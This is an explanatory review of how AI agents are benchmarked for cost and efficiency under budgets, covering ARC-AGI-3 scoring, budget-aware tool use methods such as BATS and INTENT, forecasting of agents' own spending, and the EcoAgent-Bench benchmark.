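Squaring makes the penalty for extra actions steeper. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that without squaring, an agent that needed twice as many actions as a person would score 50%, which the paper considers too generous. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning doesn't lower the score here either.

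The game score is an average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. A made-up game with five levels shows the effect.

| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 1.15 (1.56 before the cap) |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 30 | 50 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 |

The weighted total is 1 + 2.3 + 0.75 + 1.44 = 5.49, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives 36.6%. Without squaring, the agent would get 48%. A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10 out of 15, or 66.7%. This prevents an agent from making up for an unfinished game by playing the early levels quickly. The overall score is the average of the game scores.

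Scoring each level separately means a short level can matter as much as a long one. In one game, level 6 takes about ten times as many actions as level 1, so without separate scores, a slightly inefficient attempt at level 6 would outweigh everything the agent did on level 1.

To save money, the evaluators stop an agent once it has used five times the human baseline on a level. The researchers call the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed at that point would earn only 4%. But an agent that completed every level at six times the baseline would score 2.8% without this limit and zero with it. The best score when the benchmark came out in March 2026 was 0.5%, so the limit could have hidden a meaningful difference between models then.

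### Objections to the human baseline

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players, and that scores on each level were capped at 100%. Critics objected that this compared models with an unusually good player, although ARC Prize advertised the games as solvable by ordinary people. The critics also suspected that people who sign up for puzzle tests are better at puzzles than most.

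ARC Prize changed both rules in April. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the old baseline rewarded luck. On at least one level, an early choice that the player had no way to judge could put the lowest action count out of reach, and with a very good player as the reference, that choice could dominate the score. Using the middle player instead makes a considerable difference on a single level. If five people finish in 12, 18, 25, 30 and 60 actions, an agent that takes 36 scores 25% against the second-best player and 48% against the middle one. Overall, though, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

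The higher cap addresses a different problem by letting good levels make up for a weaker one. A player might easily beat the baseline on the first four of five levels but take slightly too many actions on the last, scoring 0.81 on that level. That player got 93.7% for the game under the old rule and gets 100% under the new cap.

ARC Prize replies that it recruited participants from the general public without selecting them for puzzle-solving ability. However, the baseline still doesn't represent the typical participant, because it covers only people who completed the level. ARC Prize's data for the 25 public games list 342 attempts, of which 145, or 42%, reached the end. In one game, only two of 12 people did, so the baseline for its last level is the higher of their two action counts. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each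 one. Those who gave up can't easily be included, because they have no action count for the level they didn't finish.

Neither people nor models were told to limit their actions. ARC Prize paid participants $5 for each game they solved, however many actions they used, and the prompt for models states only that the goal is to win. The score therefore measures how efficiently people and models use actions by default.

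A low score can have more than one cause, as can a low total in a planning competition. An agent could score 25% overall by finishing every level with twice as many actions as a human, or by matching people on some levels and failing the rest.

#### What a model is allowed to remember

The largest dispute has been over the software that runs the model. At launch, the official tests gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. ARC Prize argued that scores achieved with custom software would reflect the skill of the people who wrote it. In one of its tests, such software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. According to The Decoder, Chollet argues that a generally intelligent system should handle a new task without special help, since ordinary people can.

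In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI objected that the official setup understated what its model GPT-5.6 Sol could do. The model's score tripled when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense long histories. These are general-purpose settings, so Chollet's argument against special help has less force here. A model that loses its reasoning after each move may also have to spend moves rediscovering what a person would remember.

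### From below 1% to fewer actions than people

In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached nearly 100%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of results on 55 games that aren't public. Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,098 in the standard setup, where the model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. It scored 99.9% for $18,817 with a "provider adapter", which preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

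Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best score without it. Constantin also warns against the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the standard setup.

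With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, so the main obstacle for these models had been working out the rules. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even once they could solve the games.

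The score doesn't measure how many more actions a model could save. An agent that completes a level in half as many actions as the human would score 4.0 without the cap, but it gets 1.15, the same as for an improvement of about 7%. A model at 100% could still be using twice as many actions as necessary. Measuring that would require the optimal playthroughs, which the official score doesn't use.

Newer models have improved further, particularly in the standard setup. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the adapter in November, as TecStudio reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest results for both setups.

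| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Much smaller systems can now do well too. In ARC Prize's 2026 competition, entries had to run on limited hardware without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard using a single graphics card for nine hours. Its agents test each idea about a game's rules with a short series of actions. They save confirmed rules and rejected ideas in files so they don't spend more actions testing them again.

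## How do agents perform under a fixed budget, and do they know what they will spend?

An evaluator can test an agent under a fixed budget without knowing the task's minimum cost, by stopping the agent at the limit and scoring what it has produced. Repeating the test with several limits shows how the agent uses a larger budget. Standard agents often gain little from the increase because they stop long before the limit.

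### Agents that leave their budget unspent

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. One of the agents' two tools runs a search and returns short extracts, and the other fetches the full text of a page. Each tool has its own limit, so a budget of 10 allows up to 10 searches and 10 page visits per question.

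The researchers first ran a standard agent that isn't shown how much of its budget is left. These results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching.

| Budget per tool | Correct answers | Average searches | Questions that reached the search limit | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | Not given | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 9.2% | 8.0 cents |
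| 50 | 12.4% | 14.0 | 0.8% | Not given |
| 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 0% | 9.9 cents |

Raising the budget from 50 to 100 searches made almost no difference, because fewer than 1% of questions used all 50. The agent typically stopped after about 14, when it either settled on an answer or got stuck. The researchers call this a performance ceiling. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran about twice as many searches with a budget of 100 and still answered only 10.0% of the questions correctly, so searching more isn't enough by itself.

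Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate the costs in the last column by adding the price of the model's tokens to a flat $0.001 for each search or page visit. With a budget of 100, the standard agent's tool calls cost about 1.6 cents per question and its tokens cost more than 8 cents. The budget limits token costs, the larger part of the total, only indirectly, because an agent that makes fewer calls has less to read.

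### Telling the agent what it has left

The researchers wrote Budget Tracker, a small addition to the prompt, to help agents use their budgets. After every tool result, it lists how much of each budget the agent has used and how much remains. It also includes advice, such as to run three to five varied searches at once when at least 70% of the budget remains, and a single focused search when less than 30% remains.

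The researchers tested the tracker on web questions, customer-service conversations in a simulated shop, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The last two use a single limit for all tool calls.

| Task and model | Budget | Success without tracker | Success with tracker | Cost per task, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% | 5.2 and 6.8 cents |
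| Web questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 per tool | 12.6% | 14.6% | 9.9 cents and not given |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% | 2.6 and 2.7 cents |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% | 2.9 and 3.0 cents |
| Programming, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% | 18.5 and 18.9 cents |
| Programming, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 21.6 and 23.3 cents |

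The tracker raised the success rate in every row, and it raised the cost in every row that gives both figures. Liu, Wang and colleagues emphasise that on web questions, the tracker with a budget of 10 matched the standard agent with a budget of 100 and cost 31% less. But the standard agent with a budget of 10 cost less than either. The tracker's gains on web questions, about two points, are not much larger than the reported uncertainty of 1.2 points.

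The gain is much larger on programming tasks with a budget of 50. The standard agent averaged 46 calls, so it must often have reached the limit before finishing. Knowing the limit may have helped the agent submit a fix in time. The experiments don't separate the effect of the running totals from that of the advice.

### Why the best agent within a budget can be the most expensive

BATS ("Budget Aware Test-time Scaling") combines the tracker with planning and answer checking. The agent first sorts the clues in a question into those that help it find candidates and those that help it check them. It keeps a checklist of what it has tried, including failures, so that it doesn't repeat them. When it proposes an answer, the model checks that answer against each clue and decides, based partly on the remaining budget, whether to accept it, keep going or switch to a different approach.

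BATS keeps starting new attempts after it accepts an answer, until it uses up one of its budgets. A language model then picks the best of the accepted answers. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a budget of 100, this raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 24.6%. On a Chinese version of the test, accuracy rose from 31.5% to 46.0%.

BATS also used 87 searches per question where the standard agent used 14. The following table compares the agents by cost per correct answer.

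| Agent | Correct answers | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, budget 10 | 10.3% | $0.052 | $0.50 |
| Budget Tracker, budget 10 | 12.8% | $0.068 | $0.53 |
| Standard, budget 100 | 12.6% | $0.099 | $0.79 |
| BATS, budget 100 | 24.6% | About $1.10 | About $4.50 |

BATS is the best agent by the budget target, but it has the highest cost per correct answer. Each correct answer it added over the standard agent at the same limit cost about $8. Those additional questions were probably harder, so the money wasn't necessarily wasted. BATS is the right choice for a user with $1.10 to spend on each question.

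For a fairer comparison, the researchers also let the standard agent run repeatedly and took the most common answer. On 200 BrowseComp questions, BATS was more accurate than this method at every budget they tried.

A version of BATS that stops at the first accepted answer comes closer to saving money. On the Chinese questions, its accuracy rose from 29.8% with a budget of 3 to 37.4% with a budget of 200. It reached 37% for about $0.23 per question, while repeated runs of the standard agent needed more than $0.50. On BrowseComp, however, stopping early lowered accuracy from 24.6% to 18.7%. Some of the answers that passed the check must have been wrong, so the agent couldn't tell when further spending was unnecessary.

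None of these experiments required an agent to find an answer using as little of its budget as possible, and nobody knows the smallest budget needed to answer the questions. The experiments show that agents can use a larger budget to answer more questions correctly, but not whether they could have found the same answers with a smaller one.

### Checking a plan before paying for it

Every call in these web tests uses one unit of the budget. INTENT, the method Liu, Tian and colleagues introduced with their financial analyst example, is for agents whose tools have different prices. They tested it on 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a benchmark of tasks that use real online services. Each task has a budget of 50 units and 20 relevant tools, each with a random price between 5 and 50. The average price is 27.5, so an agent that ignored prices could seldom make more than two calls.

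Before the agent pays for a call, INTENT predicts the rest of its plan. A small language model simulates a successful result for each future call, which shows what the agent would do next. Another small model estimates the probability that each call will return what the agent needs. If a call costs c and works with probability p, an agent that retries until it succeeds will spend c ÷ p on average. INTENT adds up these figures, multiplies the total by a risk factor and compares the result with the remaining budget.

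Suppose the agent has 50 units left. Its next call costs 20 and has a 50% chance of working, so the expected cost is 40. A later call costs 15 and has a 75% chance of working, which adds 20, for a total of 60. With the researchers' risk factor of 0.5, the adjusted cost is 30, so INTENT approves the call. With a factor of 1, it would reject the call and show the agent the predicted plan, including the chances of success, so that the agent could look for something cheaper.

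A factor of 0.5 accepts plans whose expected cost is up to twice the remaining budget. The agent still never overspends, because INTENT blocks any call that costs more than the remaining budget.

| Model and method | Tasks solved within budget | Runs within budget | Average tool cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no price information | 19.1% | 34.5% | 102.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prices and spending in the prompt | 30.9% | 67.2% | 43.4 |
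| GPT-4.1 mini, BATS | 53.0% | 100% | 35.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, INTENT | 63.8% | 100% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 nano, no price information | 18.1% | 24.7% | 145.8 |
| GPT-5 nano, prices and spending in the prompt | 48.5% | 87.6% | 38.1 |
| GPT-5 nano, BATS | 52.8% | 100% | 32.6 |
| GPT-5 nano, INTENT | 76.0% | 100% | 29.2 |

Telling the agents about prices greatly reduced their spending, but GPT-4.1 mini still went over budget in about a third of its runs. INTENT solved the most tasks and spent the least on tools, but it used about three times as many tokens as the agents with prices in the prompt, and the budget doesn't cover tokens. BATS was tested in an adapted version with a single limit for all tools and fewer checks, so its results may understate what the original could do.

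#### Estimating what was achievable

Some tasks may be impossible with 50 units, so Liu, Tian and colleagues also report a "budget-optimal pass rate", the number of tasks an agent solved divided by the number solvable within the budget. INTENT scored 77.8% with GPT-4.1 mini and 92.6% with GPT-5 nano. Both figures imply that about 82% of the tasks were solvable within the budget.

To count the solvable tasks, the researchers had GPT-5 nano search through possible sequences of tool calls until it had five different solutions within the budget. A task counted as solvable if a language-model judge accepted at least one of them. The researchers call this search exhaustive, but it covers only the calls that GPT-5 nano proposed. A stronger model might use a search term or a combination of tools that GPT-5 nano missed, and could even score above 100%.

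The judge can also wrongly accept or reject a solution, so the 82% is an estimate and the true figure could be higher or lower. With up to five solutions to assess, the judge has several chances to accept a wrong one and count an impossible task as solvable. CostBench's minimum is not an estimate, because its algorithm covers every valid route.

The same search could provide a rough reference minimum. If the cheapest accepted solution to a task cost 18 units, an agent that spent 40 would have a cost gap of at least 22, provided the judge was right to accept that solution. The researchers don't report this comparison. INTENT spent an average of 24.9 units, about half its budget, but that average includes failed runs, and the minimum cost might be much lower.

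### Can agents predict what they will spend?

INTENT uses separate models to predict costs. An agent that could predict its own costs could decide when to ask for more money and when to give up. Liu, Wang and colleagues observed that models often underestimate how much they will use. BAGEN, the June 2026 study that distinguishes internal from external budgets, examined models' forecasts of their own use in detail.

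Lin and colleagues first let an agent complete a task and recorded what it spent. They then showed the agent its record up to a certain step and asked how much more it would need. The agent could give a range or declare the task impossible. They repeated this for every step except the last. Because they asked after the task was finished, spending on the forecasts was kept separate from spending on the task.

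For runs that succeed, a forecast scores zero if the true remaining cost lies outside the range. Otherwise its score is

1 − (width of the range ÷ true remaining cost),

with a minimum of zero. Suppose the agent went on to use another 1,000 tokens.

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| 950 to 1,050 tokens | 0.9 |
| 800 to 1,200 tokens | 0.6 |
| 400 to 1,600 tokens | 0 |
| 600 to 900 tokens | 0 |
| "Impossible" | 0 |

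Two other scores measure whether the agent correctly predicts success or failure, and whether it flags the runs that fail and avoids false alarms.

The study used four environments. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, with a limit of 2,500 tokens. In Search-R1, the agent answers questions that require several pieces of information, with a limit of 3,500 tokens. SWE-bench allows up to 160 turns per programming task. In Warehouse, which Lin and colleagues built from company data, the agent manages stock for 24 weeks and has to watch its spending, time and storage space together. The following table gives the share of ranges that contained the amount the agent actually went on to use.

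| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% | 23.1% | 46.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 36.5% | 45.1% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44.3% | 21.4% | 36.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 20.7% | 8.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.5% | 0% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

No model was best everywhere, and only one result was above 50%. For every model in every environment, the true cost was more often above the range than below it.

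A simple calculation can sometimes forecast an agent's remaining spending as well as the agent can. If an agent has spent $300 in three of 12 turns, assuming the same rate gives a forecast of $900 for the other nine. In Warehouse, the agents usually predicted storage use better than this method did, but the method was often competitive at predicting spending in dollars.

#### Forecasting and ability

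Lin and colleagues conclude that good agents aren't necessarily good forecasters. On Search-R1, Opus completed 75.8% of tasks and Sonnet 71.1%, but Opus's predicted ranges were less accurate. The researchers report a weak correlation of about 0.35, but in one place they say it involves the accuracy of the ranges, and in another, predictions of success or failure.

In the detailed results, task success has a correlation of about 0.45 with each of these measures across the 15 combinations of model and environment with a success rate. Much of that correlation comes from Qwen3-235B, which did badly at both the tasks and the forecasts. Without it, the correlation between task success and the accuracy of the ranges is close to zero. Only 12 combinations remain, so a moderate relationship is still possible, but the results support the view that doing the tasks and forecasting are largely separate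 abilities.

#### Giving up too late

The agents were slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Even so, stopping a run at the first "impossible" would have cut the tokens used in failed runs by 28% for Opus and 64% for GPT-5.2. It would also have stopped some runs that would have succeeded, lowering success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. The net savings would be smaller, because these token reductions don't include the cost of asking for a forecast at every step.

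Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make forecasts for Sokoban, first on examples and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded good forecasts.

- Its accuracy in predicting success or failure rose from 25.5% to about 90% with the examples alone.
- The share of its ranges that contained the true cost rose from 10.5% to 47% after both stages.
- Reinforcement learning without the examples failed. The model either called every task impossible or gave answers in an invalid format.

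The same method reached 56.7% on Search-R1 and 78.5% for spending in Warehouse, so 47% isn't a general ceiling. High accuracy in predicting failure can be misleading, because a model can achieve it by calling most tasks impossible when most attempts fail. Two other small models predicted Sokoban outcomes correctly 73% and 79% of the time, yet none of their ranges contained the true cost. Models kept only 17% to 36% of their forecasting score when they moved to a different environment.

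An agent can forecast its token use accurately without planning cost-optimally. Suppose a task requires 1,000 tokens and an agent always uses 3,000. If it predicts between 2,900 and 3,100, it scores 0.93 on BAGEN, although it is about to waste 2,000 tokens. If it instead predicted the 1,000 tokens the task requires, it would score zero. BAGEN tests whether agents can use their forecasts to decide when to give up, but not whether the forecasts otherwise help them perform better within a budget.

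### Sharing a budget across many questions

In the tests described so far, each task has its own limit. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead gives models one budget for a whole series of questions. A model receives 500 questions one at a time, each about something that real users had mentioned to a chatbot, such as a product code. For each question, it can answer from memory or pay for one web search. The budget is always $10,000, but the price per search varies between tests. At $50 a search, the model can search for 200 questions, or 40% of them.

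One version of the prompt states how many searches the model can still afford. The other gives only the budget, the price and the number of searches so far, so the model has to calculate how many it has left. When the prompt stated this number, most models searched less as the price rose, but they still regularly exceeded the limit. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to the limit, and Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 3.1 hardly responded to the price. When models had to do the subtraction and division themselves, none of them controlled their spending.

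The calculation is easy, so the models probably didn't attempt it, rather than attempting it and getting it wrong. The models in these budget tests have between 3 and 120 billion parameters, and larger models might do better. The result still suggests that developers should state the remaining budget directly, as Budget Tracker does.

#### Choosing where to spend

To measure how well models chose their searches, Wu and colleagues scored answers to each question from 0 to 1, with and without a search. The value of searching is the score with a search minus the score without one, and it can be negative. GPT-OSS-120B scored 1.0 when it described "Sky Blue" from memory as a colour, but 0.58 after a search returned pages about football clubs.

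Choosing the right questions to search for can therefore matter more than the number of searches. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 on average without searching and 0.86 when it searched for every question. With perfect selection, it would have scored 0.94 while searching for 39% of the questions. When the model chose when to search, it searched for 32% of them and scored 0.85, the same as without searching.

A larger budget can make results worse. On a set of arithmetic problems, Llama scored 0.18 without a calculator, 0.14 when it could use one for 20% of the problems, and 0.04 when it could use one for 80%. Its score fell because it often handled the calculator badly.

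Perfect selection ranks the questions by how much a search improves each answer. Because all searches cost the same here and searching for one question doesn't affect another, this ranking gives the best result for any number of searches (the budget problem) and the fewest searches for any target score (the least-cost problem). An evaluator could use the ranking to calculate a reference minimum, although Wu and colleagues use it only to find the best result within a budget.

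But no model could match this ranking, which relies on knowing how each search will turn out. A model also has to decide on each question before seeing the next. Its shortfall therefore reflects poor choices and a lack of information, as does the cost gap of an agent that has to explore.

Wu and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model needs help with a question. They then used the available searches on the questions with the highest predicted need.

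| Model and method | Searches for up to 20% of questions | Up to 40% | Up to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, own choices | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B, classifier | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, own choices | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, classifier | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The classifier usually helped, but part of its advantage comes from the rules of the comparison. It ranks all 500 questions before using any searches. When a model makes its own choices, only its first searches count, up to the limit. Gemma chose to search for 92% of the questions, so with a 20% limit it ran out of searches after roughly the first fifth of the series, regardless of which questions those were.

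### Training an agent to follow any budget

BATS, INTENT and the method in *Spend Less, Reason Better* add components around a model to control its spending. The third searches through possible next steps and explores fewer new options as the budget runs down. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) instead trained the model itself in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*.

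The experiments used two small models, the 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. Most of the training took place in AppWorld, where an agent writes code to carry out requests in simulated apps. One set of agents there had a limit on turns, another on tokens, and a third on calls to the apps. A fourth set learned to complete tasks in BabyAI, a simple grid world, within a limited number of turns.

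Each agent learned to handle one kind of resource, with budgets drawn at random from six values. At every turn, the prompt stated the total and remaining budget. The researchers then tested the AppWorld agents with other budgets, including some between the training values and some above them. For turns, the largest training budget was 29, and the test budgets included 32 and 36.

The study compares eleven training rewards, including one for task success alone. The table below shows how four of the other ten apply to a budget of 20 turns.

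| Reward | Success in 8 turns | Success in 16 | Success in 30 | Failure in 16 | Failure in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0 | −0.46 |
| Linear-Cost | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.40 | −0.75 |

The Gate reward is the simplest form of the budget target. Gate-Neg makes overspending worse than failing within the budget, and Sigmoid-Gate increases the penalty gradually as overspending grows. None of these three gives an agent a reason to finish in 8 turns instead of 16, but Linear-Cost does. Another reward, Dual, subtracts up to 0.5 based on how often the agent has been overspending at that budget, and up to another 0.5 based on the size of the current overspend.

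#### Results of the training

Before training, the larger model completed 37% of AppWorld tasks within 36 turns, and the smaller one completed 19%. Training on task success alone helped, but the agents still often exceeded their budgets. The better budget rewards improved both the success rate within the budget and the share of runs that stayed within it. These improvements carried over to budgets not used in training, harder AppWorld tasks, and separate personal-assistant tasks.

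Lamb and colleagues measured how far each reward fell short of the best one at each budget, and averaged the differences over eight experiments.

| Reward | Average shortfall in success within budget |
|---|---|
| Dual | 2.9 points |
| Gate | 3.3 points |
| Linear-Cost | 3.8 points |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 3.8 points |
| Gate-Neg | 6.0 points |
| Stopping each training run at the limit | 7.6 points |

The simple Gate reward performed almost as well as the best reward. It did better than stopping runs at the limit during training, perhaps because the agent could learn from what happened after it overspent. Gate-Neg generally kept agents within their budgets most reliably, but it lowered their success rate, and the researchers suggest that it made them hesitant near the limit. Most comparisons use a single training run per reward, so the order of the top four is uncertain. Even the agents that stayed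 within budget most reliably sometimes overspent, and Lamb and colleagues say that a strict budget still requires an external cutoff.

Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual also learned to fit more app calls into each turn when the budget was tight. They made about 1.9 calls per turn when they had 10 turns, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. Agents trained only to succeed made about one call per turn whatever the budget. Combining calls reduces the number of turns but not the number of calls, so it might not lower the bill if each call is charged for.

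The agents generally used more turns and tokens when the prompt gave them a larger budget. Some of that extra spending was probably worthwhile, because success rates also tended to rise with spending. But an agent that used up whatever budget it had would show the same pattern, like the one that always picks the most expensive route within its budget. Comparing only the tasks that an agent solves at both a small and a large budget would separate the two explanations, because any extra spending on those tasks would bring no additional successes.

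## Can one test check both finishing and spending well?

An agent can pass a budget test by always spending freely, or a savings test by always spending little. Neither habit works on every task in EcoAgent-Bench, a benchmark from August 2026, because only some tasks need an expensive action. Each task has a budget and a list of priced actions, and the agent has to decide how much help to buy.

### Tasks that need opposite choices

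A local search costs 18 units, deep research costs 260 and help from a person costs 520. The 304 tasks adapt questions from GAIA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, three existing sets of multi-step questions. The tasks test four decisions: avoiding needless escalation, escalating when cheap evidence is not enough, choosing between a cheaper and a stronger model, and stopping when the evidence supports no answer.

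| Family | Tasks | Cheaper action is right | Costlier action is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation questions | 115 | 0 | 115 |
| Cheap questions | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| Choice of model | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Choice of model, with fixed information | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Stopping | 10 | Agent should gather evidence, then stop | |

Two tasks show why an agent needs to look at the evidence before it chooses. Local search finds enough to answer the question in the task with a budget of 90, but not in the one with a budget of 480.

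| Behaviour | Task with a budget of 480 | Task with a budget of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Only ever searches locally | Fails, without the evidence it needs | Succeeds with up to five searches |
| Always buys deep research | Succeeds for 260 | Fails, 170 over budget |
| Always asks a person | Fails, 40 over budget | Fails, 430 over budget |
| Searches locally once, then buys deep research if needed | Succeeds for 278 | Succeeds for 18 |

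On the first task, an agent could run 26 local searches within its budget and still not have an answer. On the second, deep research might return a perfect answer, but the agent would fail for exceeding its budget.

### A limit and a reward in one score

The benchmark's utility function combines a budget limit with a reward for lower spending. A simplified function with made-up weights shows how the two parts work together. Suppose a correct answer within the budget scores

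1 − 0.5 × (cost ÷ budget),

and anything else scores zero. The zero for overspending is the budget limit. The subtraction is the reward for saving, since it shrinks as the agent spends less. With a budget of 90, an agent that answers after two local searches scores 0.8, one that needs five scores 0.5, and one that buys deep research scores zero. Under the λ formulation, which has no limit, a valuable enough answer could justify the deep research.

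The benchmark's main success rate counts a task as solved if the agent succeeds within the budget, so the agents that used two and five searches get the same mark. The benchmark tests saving by setting some budgets too low for the expensive action. This shows whether an agent chose the right kind of action, but not whether it found the cheapest way to use it.

On the model-choice tasks, a high success rate doesn't show that an agent spends well. The budget is the same whether or not the cheaper model is good enough, so it has to cover the stronger one. An agent that always chose the stronger model could therefore pass all of these tasks, including the 50 on which it wasted money.

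### Why the success rate favours constant escalation

The researchers tested four scripted policies, which are programs that follow a fixed strategy and can read the correct answers. They divided the five families into two groups. The upgrade group contains the 222 tasks in the escalation and model-choice families, and the saving group contains the 82 cheap questions and stopping tasks.

| Scripted policy | Success, all tasks | Upgrade group | Saving group | Economic consistency |
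|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetryLoop | 73.0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CopilotFirst | 76.3% | 100% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| BudgetAware | 42.4% | 50% | 22% | 22.0% |
| CheapFirst | 26.6% | 24% | 34% | 23.9% |

RetryLoop and CopilotFirst have by far the highest overall success rates because they always escalate and the upgrade group makes up 73% of the benchmark. RetryLoop passes every task in that group and none in the other.

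The economic-consistency score is the lower of the two groups' success rates. RetryLoop scores zero, whereas a plain average of the two rates would give it 50%. An agent that passed 70% of each group would rank below RetryLoop on overall success but score 70% on consistency.

But taking the lower figure discards information. An agent that passed 50% of the upgrade group would score 50% whether it passed half of the saving group or all of it. The researchers recommend reporting success for each family along with costs, and using economic consistency only as a short summary. The groups also don't cleanly separate spending from saving, since the upgrade group includes 53 tasks for which the cheaper model is enough.

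The scripted policies show that no single fixed habit succeeds on both groups. It remains unclear whether a sensible agent could do well on both, because none of the four policies passed more than 34% of the saving group, even with access to the answers. A fifth policy that chose the intended action for each task would better indicate the highest achievable score.

### How the language models did

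Three agents used tools with the stated prices. The last column shows each agent's cost per success, which is its average cost per task divided by its success rate.

| Agent | Success, all tasks | Upgrade group | Saving group | Economic consistency | Average cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 24.0% | 30% | 7% | 7.3% | 207 | About 860 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.4% | 22% | 6% | 6.1% | 268 | About 1,540 |
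| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 4% | 5% | 3.6% | 97 | About 2,500 |

All three did badly on both groups. Their ranking on economic consistency means little, because Sonnet's 7.3% is six of 82 tasks and Gemini's 6.1% is five. Sonnet's lead in overall success is more substantial. Newer models have replaced all three, so current agents may do better.

GPT-5.4 had the lowest average cost but the highest cost per success. Its average cost was low mainly because it stopped or answered early. The researchers varied its budget on the 115 escalation questions, where the intended route costs about 322 units. It never used deep research with a budget of 202 units, used it once with 370, and used it three times (about 3% of runs) with 644. It called no tools in 64% to 79% of runs, depending on the budget.

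On the 72 cheap questions, a larger budget led all three agents to spend more, even though cheap evidence was enough.

| Budget | Average cost, GPT-5.4 | Average cost, Claude Sonnet | Average cost, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 34 | 122 | 116 |
| 240 | 62 | 161 | 191 |
| 480 | 90 | 191 | 248 |

Gemini bought unnecessary deep research in 19.4% of runs at the highest budget, compared with 1.4% at the other two. Sonnet bought it only once in the experiment, at the highest budget. But Sonnet spent an average of 122 units when its budget was 90, almost enough for seven local searches. Its overspending at that budget came from other actions, so an evaluator who counted only unnecessary deep research would have missed it.

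### What cost per success leaves out

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define cost per success for a single problem as

expected cost of one attempt ÷ probability of success.

If attempts are independent, this ratio is the expected cost of getting one correct answer. It is infinite if the model never succeeds. The calculation also assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer and stop paying for more attempts.

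The figures for EcoAgent-Bench mean something different because they pool many tasks with one attempt at each. GPT-5.4's 2,500 units are the total cost of its runs divided by its few successes. Someone with 2,500 units to spend on a particular task couldn't expect GPT-5.4 to solve it, since the agent might fail the same way every time.

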